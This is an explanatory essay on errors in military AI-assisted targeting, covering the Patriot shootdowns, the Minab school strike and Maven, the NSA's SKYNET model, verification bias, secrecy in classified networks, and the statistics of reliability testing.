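On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars (*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The battery's crew believed the missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

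The battery's crew also had very little independent evidence. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had probably lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had poor access to the wider air picture. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just the threat in Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

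Patriot missiles next shot down a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, recounts that crews had been keeping their launchers on standby since the Tornado's loss. Then Patriot computers reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as a preparation, but the system was still in automatic mode and only the standby setting had kept it from firing, so the missiles launched. The officer had the authority to stop the launch but seems not to have understood that the order would allow it.

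Between these two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot had fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting the aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

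With so few real missiles, even a tiny error rate matters. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, for a precision of 69%. If it misclassified one in 1,000, it would raise 41 false alarms, and precision would fall to 18%.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support them. It also noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in exercises before the war, a problem the Army had seen but not fixed when it sent crews into combat.

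### The record and the 2019 note

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, satellite images and outside investigators.

The school's building was once part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that images showed a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate entrance for the school by 2016. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's retelling of a Bloomberg investigation, says the school had painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings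 by 2018. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had its own website and appeared in a local business listing.

U.S. Central Command took its target coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the Minab school building as part of the base, according to a preliminary finding reported by the New York Times and cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

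The target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. An analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after it was first listed, and nobody corrected the entry. An official told AP that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

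Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground markings were visible from space by 2018. If both dates are right, someone looking closely for signs of a school might have found them even in the old pictures. But a reviewer asked to confirm a naval facility might not have looked for signs such as a football pitch.

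### The warnings and the approval

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, The New Arab reports. In a later CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

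It isn't clear how many targets carried such a warning. If only a few did, commanders ignored an unusual signal about this site. If most of the records were old, nearly every target would have had one, and the warnings would have given commanders no way to tell which records were dangerously wrong. The second possibility is plausible, since The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Such widespread warnings would not excuse the decision, because commanders could have struck fewer sites on the first day.

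American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan. Work on target lists took minutes with the Maven Smart System, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

Some people who might have caught the mistake were not there, and others may not have been asked. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Albergotti describes another review in the last day or two before a strike, when staff could have a computer compare old and new images of a suspicious site. It is also unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

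Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. The Pentagon had cut these specialists by about 90% across the department, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped the office's work updating no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Bryant also said staff already knew the list was out of date, so a larger office might not have corrected the Minab entry in time.

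The people approving the target could have rejected it, but they had little time and were probably looking at the same wrong record as everyone else. The 2019 note was the independent evidence they needed, and an internet search might also have supplied it.

### The dead

At first, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165. Later counts by name were lower. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead from public sources, partly by reconstructing family trees. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also counted 157.

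| Source of the count | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April 2026 | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, range reported by AP | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March 2026 | At least 175 | "Scores" |

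The figure of 182 probably comes from mistaking 168, which other accounts give as the total number of dead, for the number of children. Both counts by name found far fewer than 168 children. Early totals were also harder to get right because the explosions left many bodies in pieces. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman quoted by Airwars said about 40% could not be identified at first. The prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156 after further investigation.

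### The damage assessment and the withheld inquiry

After a strike, the American military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission.

Cohen reports that staff finished the first two stages within a week, and that these indicated the United States was responsible. The third stage had not begun by early July. According to Cohen's sources, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always does this work after a notable strike, but this time nobody had ordered it to.

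A US official gave CNN another explanation, saying that the Pentagon meant its internal investigation to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said that they could have, and also suggested a political motive. A year earlier, the agency's third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claims of success, and the agency's director later lost his job. That history makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show why nobody ordered the Minab review.

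An officer from outside Central Command led the separate investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, which Central Command then held on to. The US official said the failures went back years and needed more examination. Meanwhile, according to Cohen, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the people involved had told investigators. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used that information.

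Members of Congress couldn't get the Pentagon's findings either. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a formal demand for them on 13 July. Some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, and Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told AP that Congress had not received enough information. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit responsibility for a mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians.

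In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission said that leaving the old entry uncorrected "went beyond mere negligence". According to Crust News, the State Department rejected the report as not credible.

Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation until after the 3 November midterm elections. On 23 October, EconoTimes found that no release date had been announced, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

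### The dispute over AI's part

Reporters asked about AI within days of the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

In March, former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people doing intelligence work were to blame. They said the naval base was a fixed target, probably on a list that Central Command had maintained for years, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In their view, the mistake came before any software was involved, and better AI could have prevented it by comparing old and new images. Some of this is speculation about normal procedure by people who did not say they had seen the Minab file.

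In Bloomberg's September investigation, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review described outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and overreliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' summary, the site was listed in military records as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack, so the newsletter headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is an overstatement.

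The two accounts are partly compatible, because people could have left a wrong entry in the database and others could then have trusted software that repeated it. The remaining disagreement is about whether Maven made the strike more likely. If the base had been on a target list for decades, commanders might have attacked it on the first day without Maven. But without Maven, which cut hours of work to minutes, they might have had to choose a shorter list or spend longer on each site.

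What Maven did when it "recommended" the school is important but unclear. A machine-learning model might have ranked the site highly after weighing several sources, or the platform might only have filtered the existing database for Guard facilities, which ordinary software could do. According to Klare, senior officials said Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons, but that doesn't show how it handled any one site.

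The role of language models is even less clear. The Decoder says that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that such models were not yet capable of making targeting decisions. Neither account shows that Claude processed anything about the school.

There is better evidence of automation bias, though it is secondhand. According to Erfan, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. They seem to have assumed from the lack of a warning that someone or something had checked the record. The students in the 1999 experiment made the same mistake when their aid gave no warning.

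This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the target-development platform did warn about old intelligence. Perhaps commanders saw the warnings and bypassed them, and staff further along saw only the resulting list. The warnings may also have appeared in a different program from the recommendations. The system's records could settle this, and could also show who approved the school as a target and how long that person spent on it. The published accounts don't establish either of those details.

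Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. According to Erfan, after the strike Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. Central Command's targeting staff can now use AI to check targets as well as to propose them. The published descriptions don't include figures for how many wrong targets the new check finds.

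Such a check could help a great deal if it uses separate evidence, such as recent images or public maps. If it uses only the same database, it will again identify the site as a naval base. The check will also raise false alarms. Suppose five of 1,000 proposed targets are protected sites, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Reviewers would get about 54 warnings, of which four or five would be right. They could investigate 54 sites in a day or two, but only if commanders were willing to wait. In February, commanders had bypassed existing warnings. Staff might also look less carefully at the 946 targets without a warning, one of which would be a protected site about half the time.

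Retired General Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, has put most of the responsibility on the command. The Decoder reports that he told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do it. In his interview with Albergotti, he also warned of "short-circuiting critical human review".

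Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Supporters of AI targeting argue that it reduces civilian harm overall, even if some strikes go wrong. A rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that targeting became less accurate, because commanders may have ordered more strikes or struck more crowded places. To compare accuracy before and after Maven, an investigator would need the number of strikes in each period and a reliable finding on who or what each one hit.

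## Why errors stay hidden when the data is secret

Before developers can correct a model's mistake, someone has to notice it. If the model misidentifies an object in an image, an analyst must find out what the object was, compare that with the model's answer, record the error and report it to someone who can change the model. Someone else should then check that the change worked. Civilian software companies also lose track of errors at each of these steps. Secrecy makes the problem worse because fewer people can notice an error, and the rules forbid some of those who do from telling others.

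### Finding out what was really there

Some military models get their ground truth almost automatically. If a model predicts that an aircraft engine will wear out, a mechanic eventually opens the engine and looks. But if a model identifies an object in enemy territory as a missile launcher, analysts may never learn whether it was right. If commanders bomb the object, there may be little left to identify, and if they leave it alone, it may drive off before the next satellite passes.

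The ground truth can also arrive late. In 2023 an American strike in Syria aimed at an al-Qaida leader killed a farmer. According to CENTCOM (US Central Command), its commander ordered an investigation on 6 June, and the investigators finished on 15 November. ABC News' *US airstrike targeting al-Qaida leader in Syria killed a farmer* reported that the command didn't announce the result until May 2024 and kept much of the investigation classified. If a model had helped to pick that target, its developers would have waited at least five months for the ground truth, and units might have been using a different version by then.

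Official findings also leave out many cases. Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the American-led coalition's war against Islamic State, while the coalition has admitted to 1,437. The two counts rest on different evidence, and many of these people probably died near a target the coalition had identified correctly. Still, a developer who relied only on official findings for ground truth would learn of fewer than one in five of the deaths Airwars recorded.

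A developer can learn little from an admitted mistake if nobody knows whether a model was involved. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later admitted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But when Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about the case, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. The admission came in a quarterly report on the last day of 2024, and Airwars found that the report didn't make clear whether the two deaths it acknowledged had happened in Iraq or in Syria on the same day.

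If the spokesperson was right, the military doesn't know which strikes were AI-assisted, so it can't work out how often those strikes go wrong. The targeting software's logs might record which strikes used AI, but someone would have to search them.

### Checking only the alarms

Analysts mostly check what a model flags, since an alarm gives them something to look at. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are targets.

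| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,770 | 9,820 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector's recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Analysts who check only the flagged objects can't calculate that figure, because the 50 missed targets are among 9,770 other objects that nobody examined. As far as they can tell, recall could be anywhere from 100%, if the detector missed nothing, to 1.5%, if every unflagged object was a target.

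People checking a detector's alarms can make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose 30 of 180 alarms are false, but the reviewers recognise only 10 of them because the other 20 look like launchers to them too. They will record an error rate of 5.6%, when the true rate is 16.7%, and file those 20 as confirmed targets. If developers then retrain the detector on the 170 "confirmed" images, about 12% of the labels will be wrong, and the detector will learn to repeat the mistake. A later test using the same labels would count that mistake as a correct answer.

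Medical researchers call this kind of distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose result is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, studies that verify only positive results overestimate recall and underestimate the share of healthy people the test clears.

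In the launcher example, both distortions are as large as they can be because people checked only what the detector had flagged. The checked cases include no targets it missed and no non-targets it cleared, so its recall and false-positive rate both appear to be 100%.

Precision is easier to estimate. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that the estimate stays unbiased if the choice of cases to verify depends only on the test result, but not if other information also affects the choice. Analysts who checked a random half of the alarms and recognised every false one would get a fair estimate of precision, but they would underestimate it if they checked mainly alarms that a second source had already cast doubt on.

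To estimate recall, somebody has to examine objects that the detector did not flag. Suppose analysts take 500 of the 9,820 at random. On average they will find two or three missed targets, which they can scale up to the whole group. If they find three, they will estimate 59 missed targets and a recall of 72%, close to the truth. But they could easily find only one, which would put recall at 88%, or five, which would put it at 60%. About 7% of the time they would find none and might conclude that the detector misses nothing. The prostate study's title refers to this problem, that the standard corrections work badly when researchers have found few missed cases.

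A larger sample would help reveal errors, but on a secret network only cleared analysts can examine it, and they also have alarms to review. A hospital learns of some errors without any extra checking, because patients whose cancer a test missed eventually fall ill and come back. An army gets few such corrections, and learning that it missed a launcher because the launcher fired can come with serious harm.

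People's decisions can hide outcomes as well. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants bail, so a model's predictions about defendants held in jail can't be checked. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as a general problem, in which the evaluation data come from the same system of decisions that the new model is supposed to improve. Likewise, an officer who rejects a proposed target may never learn whether it was real.

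One statistical way round this is to compare decision-makers. If one officer investigates far more doubtful objects than another, and chance decides who gets which object, the first officer's results give an idea of what the second is missing. This takes many officers and pooled records, which a small compartment doesn't have. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses another method for neurological patients whose treatment prevented anyone from seeing whether they would have recovered. It scores a model normally on patients with known outcomes and uses experts' best guesses for the rest. Intelligence analysts could do the same for objects that nobody identified, though they would often be guessing from the same image the model used.

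### SKYNET

The most detailed public example of a secret model's test results comes from a leak. In 2012 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was searching Pakistani mobile-phone records for al-Qaida couriers in a programme called SKYNET. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists slides describing the programme, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

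The NSA presentation *SKYNET* (2012) examines whether a computer can use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly". The researchers described each phone by 80 measurements of its calls and travel. They had seven known examples, each a pairing of a phone number with a SIM card's identity. They trained a model on six, tested whether it could pick out the seventh, and repeated this until each had been left out once. For comparison, they drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

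They then looked at what share of these ordinary phones a model would flag with its threshold set to catch half the couriers. The table applies each rate to the roughly 55 million phones that the NSA searched.

| Method | Examples used in training | False-alarm rate, half the couriers missed | Phones wrongly flagged out of 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | Known couriers | 20% | 11 million |
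| Random forest (many simple decision rules that vote) | Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest | Known couriers, plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The additional phones came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". Analysts kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns, so the model may have partly learned how analysts already expected couriers to travel.

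Couriers are so rare that even the lowest of these false-alarm rates gives poor precision. If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the best model would flag 50 of those phones and 4,400 others, a precision of about 1%. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, observe that a false-alarm rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good in a spam filter. In a search for terrorists, the same rate could lead to thousands of people being falsely accused or killed.

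The rates are also doubtful. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, objected that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that the assessment would be worthless if it had used the same records for both. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the NSA did not appear to have tested the model on new data.

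The slides show that the researchers held out each known courier before testing on that courier, which partly answers the second objection but not the first. A model that finds four out of seven couriers could have a true recall of anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The seven also may not have been independent. A second presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists frequent swapping of SIM cards and handsets among the suspicious behaviours. If two of the seven pairs belonged to one courier who swapped cards, or to two who travelled together, holding out one pair would have left a near-copy of it in the training data.

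The false-alarm rate also rests on little evidence, since 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight phones. Nobody seems to have checked whether any of those eight belonged to a courier.

As their one check on real use, the researchers ran the best model on all 55 million phones and found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. Picking 500 at random would have given fewer than one. The slides present this as a sign that the work was on the right track, and call the results preliminary. The result is good evidence that the model could find phones like the ones the NSA was already watching. But surveillance shows only that an analyst suspected someone, perhaps because of the same travel patterns. The slides also give no outcome for the other 479 phones.

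Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job took him to the places and people that couriers visited. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaida, but he "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept. He already had a terrorist watch-list number, so the label probably came from an older file rather than the model.

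Hosni and Vulpiani argue that the model wasn't simply wrong, because a journalist who interviews al-Qaida's leaders is linked to the organisation in one sense. The phone records couldn't show whether Zaidan was carrying messages or reporting the news. The watch list could have made this mistake harder to find, because if his file was wrong, an analyst who checked the model against it would have found a record that seemed to confirm the model's answer.

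The public doesn't know what the NSA did with the scores. The leaked slides don't show that the programme was "killing thousands of innocent people", although the press coverage in 2016 followed an Ars Technica article whose web address suggested that it might be. The second presentation lists the courier models as one tool among many, and includes a "human in the loop" to analyse and prioritise the travel reports. Popular Science noted that the government was evidently not treating every match as a threat, since American drones had killed at most about 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. It added that the NSA might since have refined or dropped the method. But a former NSA director had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, and The Intercept reported that such records often helped to identify drone targets.

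The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. The courts didn't settle the matter either. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American who alleged that the United States had tried to kill him, lost his lawsuit after the government invoked the state secrets privilege.

In a comment on SKYNET, the blog emptywheel noted that the government often did not know who its drones had killed. Without that ground truth, a system built on phone records could not learn from its mistakes. If analysts record an unidentified dead man as a militant when he was not one, a false alarm is counted as a correct identification.

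### Corrections that stay in one compartment

Even when an analyst finds an error, secrecy can keep the correction from people who need it. For example, an informant might report that a "launcher" a detector found last week is made of plywood. Anyone who read the correction could guess that the Americans have a source near the site, so it would go into the compartment that protects the informant. Analysts outside that compartment would still see a confirmed launcher, and the detector's developers would never learn that it had misclassified plywood as a launcher.

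Compartments also make it harder to see that an error is part of a pattern. Suppose ten compartments use the same detector, each reviews 200 alarms a month, and one alarm in 500 comes from the same fault. In any given month, a compartment has about a 6% chance of seeing the fault at least twice, so most will treat it as a one-off. If they pooled their 2,000 alarms, the chance would be about 91%.

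Some barriers have more to do with engineering than with secrecy. Lowering a document's classification wouldn't help much if the receiving system couldn't read the file. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who was in charge of building the Air Force's battle network, named incompatible data formats among his toughest problems and said he had separately owned systems "all over the place". David Ware, a consultant at McKinsey, said that classification and suppliers' proprietary formats both make it hard to get data and tools into the same place.

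The Pentagon hopes that AI can fix some of the classification problem. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. The trial is to start within six months. If it succeeds, Lawrence reports, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which are the first decisions about how to protect a piece of information. Hundreds of officials can currently make those decisions. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If a tool processed all of them and got 1% wrong, it would misclassify 1.4 million pages.

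Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification and help organisations, including allied forces, share information. He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do. An adversary might piece together a secret from several declassified items, or steal shared information from an ally with weaker security.

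ACME could have the same ground-truth problem as a target detector. If its developers train or score it on officials' past decisions, the "correct" answers will include the errors the Air Force complained about. User feedback will be lopsided too. If the tool classifies a document too low, a security officer may notice or the information may leak, but if it classifies one too high, the people who needed it may not know it exists, so they can't complain. Adjusting the tool in response to complaints would therefore probably make it over-classify more. Reviewers could avoid this by checking a random sample of its decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models it would use.

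### What developers and outside researchers can see

A company that sells a model to the public can learn from complaints, crash reports and, if its privacy terms allow, the conversations themselves. It loses most of this information when the model moves to a classified network. In April 2026, while fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* reports that Anthropic also denied in the filing that it could manipulate Claude on those networks.

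Anthropic had a legal interest in making these statements, but they fit with how an isolated network works. They also helped answer the Pentagon's worry that a supplier might interfere in operations. The isolation that prevents interference also prevents the supplier from seeing failures. Anthropic knew in general terms what the agencies used Claude for, and listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses, but it could not learn from this that Claude had left a port out of a particular summary.

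Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. Such tests can catch many failures, but only those the testers think to look for, and developers often learn about unexpected ones from users. A company can put cleared engineers on the secret network to collect examples, but they may not be allowed to share them with the colleagues who train the model. The engineers could describe the failure in unclassified words, such as "it sometimes drops place names", and their colleagues could try to reproduce it with public documents. They probably won't succeed if the fault depends on the format of a secret report.

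Outside researchers have even less information. Shaya could check how much a network relied on the background because anyone can download the MSTAR radar images, but nobody outside the government can run the same check on Maven. After the Minab strike, an analyst quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said it was difficult to tell whether AI had made an error without knowing what intelligence had gone into the system. Ball could criticise SKYNET's statistics only because of the leak, and by then the slides were more than three years old.

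### The "double black box"

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box". Secrecy hides national security decisions from most of the people who might check them, and even the users and programmers of an AI system often can't explain how it reached a recommendation. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that the two together make it harder to tell whether a decision was lawful and effective, who is responsible for an error, and what the government's reasons were. In her account, secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even in officials who mean well.

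In a lecture summarised in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks explained that Congress depends on the executive branch for its information, and that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case and then tend to defer to the government. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed or whether analysts used AI to write an important report. As a result, Congress may not even know which incidents to investigate, according to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book.

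An agency can mislead its overseers with true statements. The detector in the earlier example was right about 9,920 of the 10,000 objects, so an official could tell a committee that it was 99.2% accurate. The official could add that analysts had found errors in only 5.6% of its alarms. The committee could not tell from either figure that the detector missed a quarter of the targets. Even if a member knew to ask about recall, the agency might not have measured it.

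Deeks proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to approve certain uses and report them to Congress. Patel, who works at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for civil liberties, thinks reporting would be an improvement but would be harder than it is for covert operations, which officials can report one by one. A battlefield AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results, so Congress would have to decide which of them it wanted to hear about, and its staff would need the expertise to understand them.

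At a panel on the book, Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use (Virginia Law Weekly, *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*).

Lederman has a point about counting errors, because a tester who has the correct answers can measure a detector's precision and recall without understanding its internal numbers. But his question assumes that the AI is accurate, and secrecy makes that hard to establish. The inner workings matter more when a lawyer asks why the software proposed a particular building, or when a unit wants to know whether a test result from the desert will hold in a forest. Still, secrecy seems a bigger obstacle to finding errors than the model's opacity, and a government could reduce secrecy a little without any new science.

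### The case for secrecy

An enemy can use a list of a model's errors to evade the model. Suppose a detector finds 80% of launchers in clear weather and 30% in bad weather, and four days in five are clear. If the enemy moves launchers without regard to the weather, the detector finds 70% of them. If the enemy learns the two figures and moves launchers only in bad weather, the detector finds 30%. An enemy could guess that cloud and snow are a problem for cameras, but would find it harder to guess that a certain netting, or a certain angle to the sensor, makes the detector miss a launcher. Publishing that would be reckless.

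Defenders of secrecy can also argue that the public doesn't need to see the errors as long as cleared people examine them properly. The Syria investigation is a fair example of such an examination. A brigadier general led a team of ten people who had expertise in intelligence, targeting and the law of war, and who had not been directly involved in the strike. They received training in cognitive bias and red-teaming. They also had access that no journalist or academic could have got, visiting sites in three countries and interviewing more than forty witnesses.

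That investigation took more than five months, however, and covered one strike. Reviews like it could examine only a tiny and unrepresentative share of the thousands of targets that American forces hit in Iran. The commander responsible for the region ordered the investigation, and his command decided what to publish. It announced that the strike had complied with the law and that the investigation had found "several issues that could be improved", but didn't name them. Outsiders can't tell whether the issues included a faulty model or a faulty record, or whether anyone fixed them.

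Keeping weaknesses from an enemy is a strong reason not to publish a detector's miss rates, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a cleared tester, another compartment that uses the same detector, or the engineers who could fix it. Patel supports an independent board inside the executive branch with access to classified information. She also points out that the government has released edited opinions of its secret surveillance court, which suggests that it can safely disclose more than it usually does.

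Sharing errors more widely among cleared people also increases the risk of leaks, since people with clearances, such as Edward Snowden, have leaked secrets before. Agencies could reduce that risk by sharing less about each error. An analyst could often pass on the image and its correct label without mentioning the informant who supplied the label. For the plywood launcher, even the image and label might expose the informant, unless the analyst waited until the agency could have learned the answer another way.

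## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Testers with full access to secret data still have to decide how many cases to test. A few hundred cases can show that a detector finds most launchers. But showing that an air defence system will almost never fire on a friendly aircraft can take more than anyone could run.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, and its result on one case doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough cases that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

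(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives 299 cases for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and about 3 million for one in a million. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/*p*.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. That chance also depends on how likely the system was to meet the limit before the test.

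When failures are rare, passing every test may be very weak evidence of reliability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test of 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing them all, and a model with half that rate has a 77% chance. The safer model is therefore only 1.3 times as likely to pass. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the safer model would be about 14 times as likely to pass.

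The test cases also have to be the kind the claim is about. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of launchers, testers need 299 images of launchers. If one tile in 100 contains a launcher, analysts may have to label about 30,000 tiles to find that many.

Even one failure raises the requirement by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
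| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |
| One in a million | About 3.0 million | About 4.7 million | About 6.3 million |

Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan for 299 cases but extend the test to 473 when they see one failure, and pass the system if it doesn't fail again, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

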